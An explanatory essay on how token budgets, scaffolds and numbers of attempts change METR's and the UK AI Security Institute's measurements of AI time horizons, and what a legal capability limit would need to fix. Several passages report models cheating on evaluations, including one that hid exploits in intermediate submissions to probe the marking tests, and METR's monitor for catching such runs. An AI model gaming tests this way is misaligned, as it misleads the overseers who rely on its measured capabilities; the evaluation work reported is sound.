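# Fixing the Token Budget, Running Time and Number of Attempts in a Legal Definition of an AI Time Horizon

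## What a time horizon measures and where the budget enters

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated reliability, measured by the working time a skilled person needs. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit, introduced the measure in March 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) reported that the horizon of the best systems had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

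The figure has since moved from research into politics because it expresses AI progress in units anyone can picture, and a limit on what AI systems may do could use such a unit. But a time horizon comes from a test, and whoever runs the test decides how much text the system may read and write, how long it may work and how many tries it gets. A more generous test can give the same system a longer horizon, so a legal limit means little unless the law also fixes these conditions.

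### Human time, not machine time

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation publishes its measurements, uses human completion time to gauge a task's difficulty and does not count the time the AI system spends. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean two hours of unsupervised running. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions and write code faster. METR does not publish running times because they vary greatly with the company hosting the model and the software around it.

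A system cannot lengthen its time horizon by repeating short tasks, so a customer-service bot that runs unattended for a year may have a horizon of minutes. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or many copies of a model could divide the problems among themselves. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair uncovers a fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

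### From timed people to a number

To calculate a time horizon, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to make timed attempts at each task. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times (two hours and eight hours average to four). Where nobody produced a usable time, an expert estimates one. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's enlarged suite have estimated times. Estimates are most common for long tasks. When it released that suite, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

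A time horizon also depends a good deal on which people are timed. METR's contractors start a task without prior context. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix problems in METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintain it.

Next the testers run the AI system on the same tasks, several times each (about eight in the original paper, six now), and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers then check the attempts that look like cheating and change the mark to a fail if the system did cheat.

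METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near 1 to near 0, to the chance of success against the logarithm of human time. In plain form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the chance is one half. METR gives the horizon at any other reliability p by solving for t:

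p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50% the bracket equals 1 and the answer is h. At 80% the bracket equals 1/4.

METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 26 minutes at 80%. In minutes, 26 = 137 × (1/4)^(1/β), so the slope β is ln 4 / ln(137/26), or about 0.83. (With 25 minutes, β is 0.81.) This slope is gentle, with each doubling of human time multiplying the odds of success by 2^(−0.83), about 0.56. By the same formula, GPT-5 has a 90% horizon of about ten minutes and a 20% horizon of about twelve hours, so it would fall below a four-hour legal limit set at 50% reliability but exceed one set at 20%.

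The ends of the curve deserve less trust than the middle. Writing for METR, one of the original paper's main authors pointed out that the 20% and 80% horizons are not fully independent measurements, because a curve with two parameters cannot fit the top and the bottom separately. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, almost none of them faulty, so a legislature could not at present base a rule on 99% reliability.

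METR has also since revised its estimate for GPT-5, although the model is the same. In January 2026 it raised the 50% horizon from 138 to 214 minutes (95% confidence interval 117 to 480 minutes), mainly because it had changed the tasks. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks. In November it released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

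### Inside a run

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text about the size of a short word or part of one. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. By itself, the model only produces text. The scaffold is the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop to work in. The model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and adds the result to the record, and the model reads the record and writes the next command. One such round is a turn. A run is one independent try at a task, from a fresh start until the system stops or the scaffold cuts it off.

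The basic scaffold in the original METR paper let models run Python and Bash commands until they submitted an answer or reached a preset usage threshold. The budget enters the measurement through that threshold. METR's current runs also have token and time limits, and METR's staff check afterwards whether the model had enough tokens.

When a long run fills the context window, scaffolds replace the earlier part of the record with a summary so that the run can continue. This is called context compaction. It loses some detail, but it means that the tester's limits, rather than the context window, determine how long a run can last.

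Scaffolds can change the result a great deal even when the budget stays the same. METR put the 50% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model of November 2025, at 2 hours 42 minutes with its own scaffold. With the scaffold from OpenAI's Codex product, the estimate was below an hour, though on a somewhat different set of tasks. Scaffolds also use tokens at different rates. One of METR's scaffolds, Triframe, has the model draft a plan and six candidate commands, score each candidate twice, and then execute the best. Two million tokens therefore allow fewer actions in Triframe than in a scaffold that executes the first command the model writes.

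The effect of a token budget also depends on which tokens count. If a run has 200 turns and each adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the finished record holds 200,000 tokens. But the model re-reads the growing record at every turn, and without compaction the reading adds up to about 20 million tokens. Companies that host models store the repeated part, known as cached tokens, and charge much less for it. A limit of 2 million tokens stops this run about a third of the way through if cached tokens count, but does not stop it if only newly written tokens count.

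Tokens are only one of the things a tester can limit:

| Limit | What it caps | What the tester has to spell out |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes in one run | Whether input and cached tokens count |
| Turns | Rounds of command and result | How much the model may write in one turn |
| Money | The bill for one run | Whose prices, at what date, and whether rented processors for experiments count |
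| Wall-clock time | Real hours from start to cut-off | The speed of the hardware, and whether waiting for programs to finish counts |
| Submissions | Answers the system may hand in during one run | Whether the system learns that an answer was wrong |
| Runs | Fresh starts on the same task | Whether to average the runs or keep the best, and who picks the best |

Any rule on the number of submissions needs to cover people as well as machines. In the shortest tasks of METR's original suite, people timed on multiple-choice questions could choose only one answer, to prevent guessing, while people filling in a blank could keep trying until they got it right or gave up.

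METR averages the results of repeated runs to estimate the chance that one run succeeds, so the number of runs is easy to overlook. A user who can tell a right answer from a wrong one may instead make several runs and keep the best (best-of-n). That user cares about pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. If every run had an independent 50% chance, pass@5 would be about 97%, since 1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 0.97. Real runs are less independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. If each run has an even chance on the mixed third, five runs raise the overall success rate from 50% to only about 66%, which is still a large gain for an unchanged model.

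### One task, two budgets

In a hypothetical case, a payroll program gives totals that differ by a few cents between two servers, and a skilled engineer who has never seen the program needs six hours to find and fix the cause. A tester gives this task to a model with a limit of 2 million tokens per run, counting everything the model reads and writes, including cached text. The model reads the code, rewrites the rounding rules, finds that the totals still differ, and is partway through checking the database settings when the scaffold stops the run at the token limit. The model has not given an answer, so the tester records a failure.

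A second tester uses the same model, scaffold and instructions with a limit of 10 million tokens. This run continues past the point where the first one ended. The model finds that one server sorts the records in a different order before adding them, and it submits a correct fix at 6 million tokens.

If the same thing happens across many tasks, the second tester's success curve lies further to the right, and the second tester might measure a horizon of six hours where the first measured three. Under a legal limit of four hours, the model would comply by the first tester's measurement but exceed the limit by the second's.

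The usual notation hides the budget. Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon at reliability q as the human time at which a system's success curve passes through q. Their curve depends only on the system and human time, and they note that the calculation ignores how long AIs take. The budget is implicitly part of "the system". If we make it explicit, the chance of success is p(t, B), where t is human time and B is the whole set of limits, and the horizon is a function h(B). Plotted against the budget, h(B) is the system's capability curve. It may rise and then reach a plateau, beyond which a larger budget hardly helps, but a single published horizon doesn't show where the plateau lies.

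The effect of the budget cannot be worked out from the existing success curves, which show how success falls as tasks lengthen. Analysts have read them as survival curves, in which a system runs some risk of failure with each minute of human-equivalent work and the horizon is a kind of half-life. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains that a curve drawn over many different tasks mixes how the risk changes during a task with how the tasks differ from one another. Suppose half the tasks carry a high constant risk per minute and half a low one. Nearly all the long tasks that the system completes will be low-risk ones, so the average risk appears to fall with length, although it is constant within every task. Separating the two effects requires more than the horizon curve, such as repeated runs on the same tasks. Similarly, a horizon measured at 2 million tokens does not show whether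 the runs that stopped there had gone wrong or were merely unfinished.

### The appeal to lawmakers

Some treaty proposals would cap the computation used to train a model, whereas a time horizon describes what the finished system can do, in hours of human work. In March 2025, the month the measure appeared, the Center for AI Policy's *The Rapid Rise of Autonomous AI* (2025) presented it to policymakers as a way to quantify autonomy against human performance. The measure also matters for safety, because Kwa and colleagues could not rule out that a system with a one-month horizon (167 working hours), even at 50% reliability, would be capable of catastrophic harm.

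Proposals for binding limits followed. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes enforceable ceilings on how much agency developers may build into their systems, modelled on emission standards, with mandatory stops beyond the ceiling. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested ways to control when developers build AIs above a specified capability level, in response to an open letter signed by more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies. A rule of that kind needs a measure of capability, and the time horizon is an obvious candidate. Nguyen and Fithian write that the time-horizon graph had already helped build support for a slowdown from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders, among others.

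A time horizon is in some ways an awkward legal measure of autonomy. It measures task difficulty, which is only a stand-in for autonomy. The published horizons rest on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and the same method gave horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. The scale is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A legislature could address some of these problems by specifying the tasks, the people used for comparison and the required reliability.

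The definition would still have to set the budget. To do that, its drafters need to know how much tokens, time and attempts change a system's time horizon, and whether a system that tested below the legal threshold can later exceed it when someone runs the unchanged model on a larger budget. They also need to know what it costs to test at budgets large enough to catch this, and how to write the test conditions so that a court could apply them.

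## METR's rule: enough tokens to reach a plateau

METR sets a separate token limit for each model, runs the tasks, and then checks whether the model would have done better with more tokens. If performance levels off well below the limit, METR infers that the limit did not hold the model back. A legislature could require testing at a budget on this plateau instead of writing a number of tokens into a statute. The rule has worked reasonably well for METR on software tasks of a few hours, but it gets harder to apply as tasks lengthen, and it leaves a good deal to the judgement of METR's staff.

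### How METR produces a figure

METR first tries a model on a small development set of tasks, where its staff choose a scaffold and fix faults that make runs fail for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. Testers call this elicitation, meaning the effort to bring out a model's best performance. The staff then move to a separate, larger test set so that they do not tune the scaffold to the tasks that decide the score.

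METR launches about 1,000 runs on the test set, six for each task, under a time limit it does not specify. In theory the runs take about a day, but the process usually takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks or tasks need repair.

METR then looks for cheating, by which it means raising the score through a bug in the test environment or a strategy that the task forbids. In its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used a monitor built on GPT-5 to check 385 runs. The monitor flagged 27, and human reviewers judged 14 of them to be real cheating. Marking those 14 runs as failures cut the 50% horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. Counting them as successes, and also dropping seven tasks that METR had found to be faulty, gave about 5 hours 15 minutes. Whether the model breached a four-hour legal limit would therefore depend on how the tester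 treated 4% of the runs and the seven faulty tasks.

By June 2026 cheating had become a bigger obstacle. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on its ReAct scaffold, and the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those runs. In one case the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests used to mark its answer. A rule on submissions therefore has to prevent models from probing the marking program as well as limit guessing.

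### The limits, and how METR checks them

METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget up to then. The limit was 16 million for GPT-5 and 8 million for Claude Opus 4.5, as METR (2026) reported in February.

Part of the difference comes from OpenAI's interface. METR's scaffold asks a model for several candidate actions at a time, normally in a single request. The interface for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max lacked that setting, so each action used more tokens and METR raised the limit to compensate. If a statute had fixed the budget at 16 million tokens, the model would have taken fewer actions before the cut-off, for a reason unrelated to its ability.

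METR published these totals without stating whether cached text counts. In the 200-turn run described earlier, counting re-read text raises the total about a hundredfold, so an outside tester could not repeat METR's test from the published number alone. METR released its enlarged suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026 and described the new tasks, revised human times and new testing software in detail, but gave no token limits.

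To check whether a token limit was high enough, METR graphs the horizon against tokens used. At each point, it counts runs that have not finished as failures. A run that submits a correct answer at 6 million tokens is a failure at 5 million and a success at 7 million. From the graph in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR concluded that the model used its tokens productively, that the gains were modest beyond 5 million, and that the models it had tested were unlikely to benefit from higher budgets.

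This method saves compute because one set of runs at 32 million tokens gives an estimate for every smaller budget. But it gives no information about larger budgets, so relying on it means assuming that a curve that has flattened by 32 million tokens stays flat beyond that.

The graph also probably understates what models can do on smaller budgets, which makes the early part of the curve look steeper than it is. METR reminds a model to submit its solution when its tokens are nearly gone, and for some models the score jumps at that point. Under a real limit of 5 million tokens, the reminder would come just before 5 million, and the model might submit an unfinished answer that turns out to be right. On the graph, the same run cut off at 5 million counts as a failure.

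A curve can also flatten because the model ends its runs too early. Kwa and colleagues sorted failed runs by cause in early 2025 and found that OpenAI's o1 had abandoned the task too early in 16 of 32. Extra tokens can't help a run that the model has already ended. A scaffold that sent the model back to check its work might turn some of those runs into successes, which would move the plateau to a larger budget and a longer horizon. Models have improved a great deal since o1, but quitting early was still a concern in METR's tests of commercial coding agents a year later.

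### Commercial coding agents and a fourfold budget

Many programmers use models through commercial coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which the companies have optimised for their own models. If the same models performed better in these products than in METR's general-purpose scaffolds, METR's time horizon estimates would be too low.

Nikola Jurkovic tested this for METR in February 2026, on the enlarged task suite. METR already had horizons for Opus 4.5 with ReAct, which is little more than the basic loop of command and result, and for GPT-5 with the more elaborate Triframe. Jurkovic measured Opus 4.5 again in Claude Code, which can start helper agents to search code or plan the next steps, and GPT-5 in Codex, a simple loop with a better file-editing tool. Jurkovic added messages telling each agent how many tokens it had left, checked runs for technical faults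 on tasks where the commercial products did much worse, and re-scored correct answers that the marking program had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks.

Neither Claude Code nor Codex was clearly better than the system it was compared with. Jurkovic compared them using the bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times and recalculates the result each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the redraws, or about half. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favours Triframe but is not statistically significant.

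Some failures looked like the habits of a product designed for interactive use. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs with a short report offering further help, though no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found only at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Jurkovic thought that prompting the agents not to give up early could moderately improve both.

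Jurkovic first gave each model the same token limit in both scaffolds, but worried that the commercial products might need more. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code showed less of a plateau at 8 million tokens than the other combinations, so Jurkovic repeated the measurement with 32 million, and the preliminary horizon barely changed.

| Model | Scaffold | Token limit per run | What METR observed |
|---|---|---|---|
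| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | 8 million | About level with Claude Code |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 8 million, then 32 million | Little sign of a plateau at 8 million, but a similar horizon at 32 million |
| GPT-5 | Triframe and Codex | 16 million | No significant difference between the scaffolds |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR's default scaffold | 32 million | Modest gains beyond 5 million |

The second run is better evidence than the graph, because the model actually had the larger budget. It also gives a reason to be cautious about the graph, which had suggested that the horizon might still be rising. One possible reason for the mismatch is that a model that knows its budget paces itself, so it keeps producing answers until the budget runs out, whatever its size.

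There is decent evidence that quadrupling the tokens did little on METR's software tasks for a model with a horizon of around five hours, but it comes from one model in one scaffold. Jurkovic also left out GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that might be much better at using Codex, and doubted that it would more than double the horizon, which leaves room for a smaller gain. That uncertainty is tolerable for METR's purposes, but under a legal limit of four hours, a doubling would move a system from three hours, below the limit, to six hours, above it.

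### Where the task suite runs out

METR ran these checks on 2025 models, using a suite with few long tasks. Of the 228 tasks, 66 take a person less than a minute, and no plausible token limit affects those. Only 31 take eight hours or more. If a larger budget turned one in ten of all runs on those 31 tasks from failure to success, the average success rate across the suite would rise by only about 1.4 percentage points (ignoring METR's weights for groups of similar tasks). So the curve for the whole suite can look flat while success is still rising on the longest tasks, which are the ones a limit on time horizons is about.

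The 50% horizon can also fall when a model's results improve. In March, Alexander Barry, writing for METR (2026), took the results of Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Because the logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, a few careless slips there flatten the whole curve and push its midpoint outwards. Removing them makes the curve steeper and moves the midpoint back. Extra attempts would fix such slips, so a tester who allowed more attempts might find that the 50% horizon rose less than the model's performance did.

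As models improve, there are also fewer tasks that can tell them apart. In November 2025, METR estimated the longest horizon its suite could measure by constructing a hypothetical composite agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. The composite had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven doubtful tasks. METR warned that picking the luckiest agent on each task had inflated both figures.

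A real model reached that range within three months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a METR researcher gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and called the benchmark nearly saturated. Barry found that counting only METR's private tasks lowered the model's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this excluded a few public machine-learning tasks on which it had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. METR issued its warning about horizons above 16 hours in May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

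Saturation undermines the plateau rule in particular. METR notes that many benchmarks hit a ceiling once the only unsolved tasks are subtly broken, unfair or mislabelled. A model near that ceiling will show a flat curve however many tokens it gets, because it has nothing left to solve. A model that has reached its own limit produces the same flat curve, but the first model might do much better on harder tasks with a larger budget.

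### The November 2026 update

METR's answer was to look for harder tasks. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR had access to the model for ten business days and tested its capabilities on five tasks (METR, 2026). One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition in AI research, and another tested the model's judgement of conceptual arguments. Five tasks can show a model's strengths, but they are far too few to fit a success curve at each of several token budgets and find the budget at which performance plateaus.

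On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's evidence on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, which drew on an article in *MIT Technology Review*, some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR had asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

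These tasks are closer to what a lawmaker worried about AI research would want to test, but they suit the plateau rule poorly because it relies on many runs that a program can mark as passes or fails. If staff have to read each answer, each additional token budget tested adds days of skilled work. Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as a success, and a difference between reviewers could look like an effect of the budget.

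### "Plateau" as a legal term

A statute could require testing "at a token budget sufficient to reach a plateau in performance". One advantage of this wording is that the required budget would change if models or interfaces began to use tokens at a different rate. Another is that the test would be meant to measure what a system can do given enough resources, which is what a limit on capability is for.

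A plateau check also avoids much of the uncertainty in the horizon figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A legal threshold depends on the horizon, the less stable of the two. But a plateau check compares one model with itself on the same tasks, so an error that makes every human time too long or too short by the same factor cancels out.

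Two honest testers could still disagree about whether a given curve has a plateau. Using h(B) for the horizon at budget B, a drafter might say that B is on the plateau if

h(kB) ≤ (1 + δ) × h(B)

Here k is how many times larger the comparison budget must be, and δ is the gain that counts as negligible under the law. In METR's second run of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, k was 4, and Jurkovic judged by eye that the change was small enough.

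The choice of k matters a lot. If a system's horizon grows by 10% every time the budget doubles, then with k at 2 and δ at 10%, every budget passes the test even though the curve never flattens. Over the five doublings from 2 million to 64 million tokens, a horizon of 3 hours would grow to about 4.8 hours and cross a four-hour limit.

The effect of a small budget increase is also hard to measure. With the slope calculated earlier for GPT-5, a 10% longer horizon raises the chance of success on a three-hour task from 50% to about 52%. The difference between two success rates, each from 1,000 independent runs, has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so one such test at each budget could not reliably distinguish this gain from no gain. Using the same tasks at both budgets reduces the noise, but a larger increase helps more. Over all five doublings, the chance of success on that task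 would rise to about 60%, which would be easy to detect. A statute that used the plateau rule would do better to require two budgets far apart than a series of small increases.

The definition also has to specify the scaffold, since the same model's performance can seem to plateau in one scaffold while still rising with more tokens in another. Results can also differ with the software that runs the tests. When METR moved from its own testing platform, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed, it repeated some measurements on the old tasks. The horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 122 minutes to 164, and that of OpenAI's o3 from 94 to 78. These changes were within METR's error margins, and on the enlarged suite the two platforms gave very similar results for the three models that METR compared. But a company whose model measured just over a legal limit would point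 to such differences to dispute the result.

METR can choose the scaffold because developers have so far had little reason to hide a better one. For the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, and METR accepted this without verifying it. A company that would have to withdraw a model with too long a horizon would have reason to hide a better scaffold. It would prefer one in which the model gives up early and the curve flattens at a low level. The plateau rule would then produce a low horizon even with a generous token budget.

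The comparison budget also has to suit the kind of task. Jurkovic's fourfold increase was on METR's suite of mostly software tasks. In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, success kept rising at budgets far larger than those at which METR's curves had flattened.

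## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests: the same models at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured time horizons on cybersecurity tasks with 2.5 million and with 50 million tokens per task. The 80% horizon of the best models was about seven times as long at the larger budget. If a law set its limit between the two results, those models would comply when tested with 2.5 million tokens but exceed the limit with 50 million.

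Most of the evidence comes from AISI's narrow cyber suite, a set of capture-the-flag tasks. In each, the model must find a weakness in a target system and use it to reach a hidden piece of text, the flag. Skills tested include attacking websites, breaking ciphers and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). A program can check a flag exactly, which avoids the marking disputes that come with more open-ended work.

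### The March 2026 study with Irregular

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports tests that the institute ran alongside Irregular, a company that evaluates the security risks of AI models. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on part of its own private collection of tasks. AISI allowed 50 million total tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used some form of context compaction.

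Compaction changes how much work a model can do with extra tokens. In the earlier illustration, each turn added 1,000 tokens to a record that the model re-read every time. If re-read text counts toward the budget, 2.5 million tokens run out after about 70 turns. Without compaction, a budget of 50 million, twenty times as large, would allow only about 4.5 times as many turns, because each turn uses more tokens than the last. A scaffold that cuts the record back to a short summary whenever it reaches, say, 130,000 tokens could get up to about 750 turns out of 50 million tokens, in the same range as Irregular's limit.

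Recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Older models also gained, but less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who had stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't solve them.

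AISI explained why this matters for policy with the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 percentage points over about 4.6 doublings of the token budget, or 5.4 points per doubling. At the same rate, the model would need about 650 million tokens per run to reach 50%. This curve has no obvious plateau, which makes METR's rule hard to apply.

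AISI had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, and it warned that the curves and plateaus could shift with more runs. It could not fully separate the scaffold's effect from the model's, although models with the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used a large budget. It also noted that METR's results suggest less scaling on at least some software tasks.

In June, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) presented a larger analysis, reusing AISI's cyber data for ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. The data covered 71 tasks, with five runs of each and a cap of 50 million tokens, including input, output and reasoning. The paper draws each model's curve much as METR does, from the token count at which each run first succeeded.

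All ten curves were still rising at 50 million tokens, but the test for "still rising" was lenient. It compared the success rate at 25 million tokens with the rate at 50 million, and counted a curve as rising if the gain was at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. With 355 runs per model, two more successes would be enough. The evidence that newer models gain more from extra tokens is stronger. Ranking the ten models by release date gives almost the same order as ranking them by how steeply their success rises with the budget (a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match).

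### From 2 hours to 14

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) turned results like these into time horizons. The institute measured performance across a range of token budgets and calculated the 80% horizon at each. At the frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

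Progress also appeared faster at the larger budget. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A news report, The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million.

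| Measurement on AISI's narrow cyber tasks | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon at the frontier | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |
| 80% horizon of one recent model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| Doubling time over the past year, as given by The Decoder | 67 to 91 days | 40 to 50 days |

The difference between the two trends is large enough to account for most of the gap. A horizon that doubles every 79 days, the middle of the range, doubles about 4.6 times a year. On a trend 60% steeper, it doubles about 7.4 times, and the extra 2.8 doublings multiply the horizon by nearly seven. If the trends were exact, the budget would have made almost no difference to the best models a year earlier. That is probably an exaggeration, since the March study found that older models also gained from larger budgets, and both trends are based on only a few models. Even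 so, a legislature that had written a 2.5-million-token test into law in mid-2025 would have seen the test become more lenient every few months without amending it.

A fairly small gain in success rate can lengthen the horizon sevenfold. If the success curve had the gentle slope calculated earlier for GPT-5 on METR's tasks, a model with an 80% horizon of 2 hours would need to raise its success on two-hour tasks from 80% to about 95% to reach a horizon of 14 hours. A few doublings of the budget produced gains of about that size in March. For the same reason, small errors in the success rates produce large errors in the horizon.

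### How the fit treats runs cut off by tokens

AISI describes its method as "a penalised-logistic fit to token-censored success rates". METR also fits a logistic curve. "Token-censored" means that a run counts as a failure at any budget smaller than the number of tokens it had used when it succeeded, as in METR's graphs of horizon against tokens. The tester fits a separate curve for each budget B, and the horizon h(B) rises with the budget because more runs have succeeded within it.

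Counting an unfinished run as a failure is correct when measuring what a system does within a token budget, but not when measuring what it could do. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) offers a way to separate the two for models answering questions under a token cap. It records each response's length and whether it was correct, incorrect or incomplete at the cap. It treats the incomplete responses as right-censored, meaning that observation stopped before the outcome occurred. Suppose that at some budget 50% of runs are correct, 20% are wrong and 30% are unfinished. With unlimited tokens and no second tries for the wrong runs, the success rate would be between 50% and 80%.

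These bounds help less with flag tasks. AISI told models whether they had completed the task, so a model that submitted a wrong flag could keep trying, and most failed runs probably ended because the model reached the cap or gave up. In that case the upper bound is close to 100%, and the tester has to run the model for longer to learn anything.

The penalty on extreme values keeps the estimate finite when a model succeeds at nearly everything. In that case, the data cannot show where its success rate would start to fall, and an ordinary logistic fit can push the horizon towards infinity. This makes the 14-hour figure less certain than it looks. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the longest task in the suite was 12 hours. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, a 14-hour horizon lies beyond the data, and its exact value depends partly on the strength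 of the penalty.

### Why a cap cuts off long tasks first

AISI compared how long tasks take people with how many tokens they take AI agents, using 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. For each task it took the cheapest successful run by any model it had observed. The models were 11 released from April 2025 to April 2026 for the cyber tasks, and 20 released from March 2023 to December 2025 for the software tasks. The relationship was a power law:

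N(t) ≈ c × t^α

Here N is the number of tokens, t is the human time in hours, c is the number of tokens for a one-hour task, and α is an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A cap of B tokens limits a model to tasks of up to about (B/c)^(1/α) hours, however capable it is. AISI used the runs with the fewest tokens because they suggest that the work itself requires a minimum number, so the token counts do not merely reflect wasteful agents.

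AISI's example is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database, which requires mapping the network, breaking into machines, stealing passwords and moving between hosts. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. No model AISI tested completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

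In AISI's May tests, with up to 100 million tokens, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. That version of Mythos Preview can therefore do this 20-hour task at 50% reliability, but a tester who stopped every run at 25 million tokens would have recorded no successes.

The Last Ones also gives a rough value for c, the number of tokens a one-hour task takes. If 20 hours of human work take at least 30 million tokens, c is about 1.5 to 3.7 million for α between 0.7 and 1.0. On these figures, a cap of 2.5 million tokens would cut off tasks longer than about 0.5 to 1.7 hours, depending on α, while a cap of 50 million would allow tasks of up to 30 to 40 hours.

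### How loosely tokens follow human time

A drafter should not turn this formula into a table of required budgets. In May, with only 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt. According to the formula, those tasks should have been far out of reach at that budget. Either the newest models need far fewer tokens than earlier ones, a possibility AISI acknowledges, or expert estimates overstate how long some of these tasks take people. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of the suite and had only a few human baselines for the six longest tasks.

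These results are also hard to reconcile with a frontier horizon of about 2 hours at the same cap in July. Perhaps the models failed difficult tasks that are not especially long. In AISI's April tests, an earlier version of Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks with up to 50 million tokens, so it still failed some attempts even with a large budget. AISI may also have changed its tasks between May and July.

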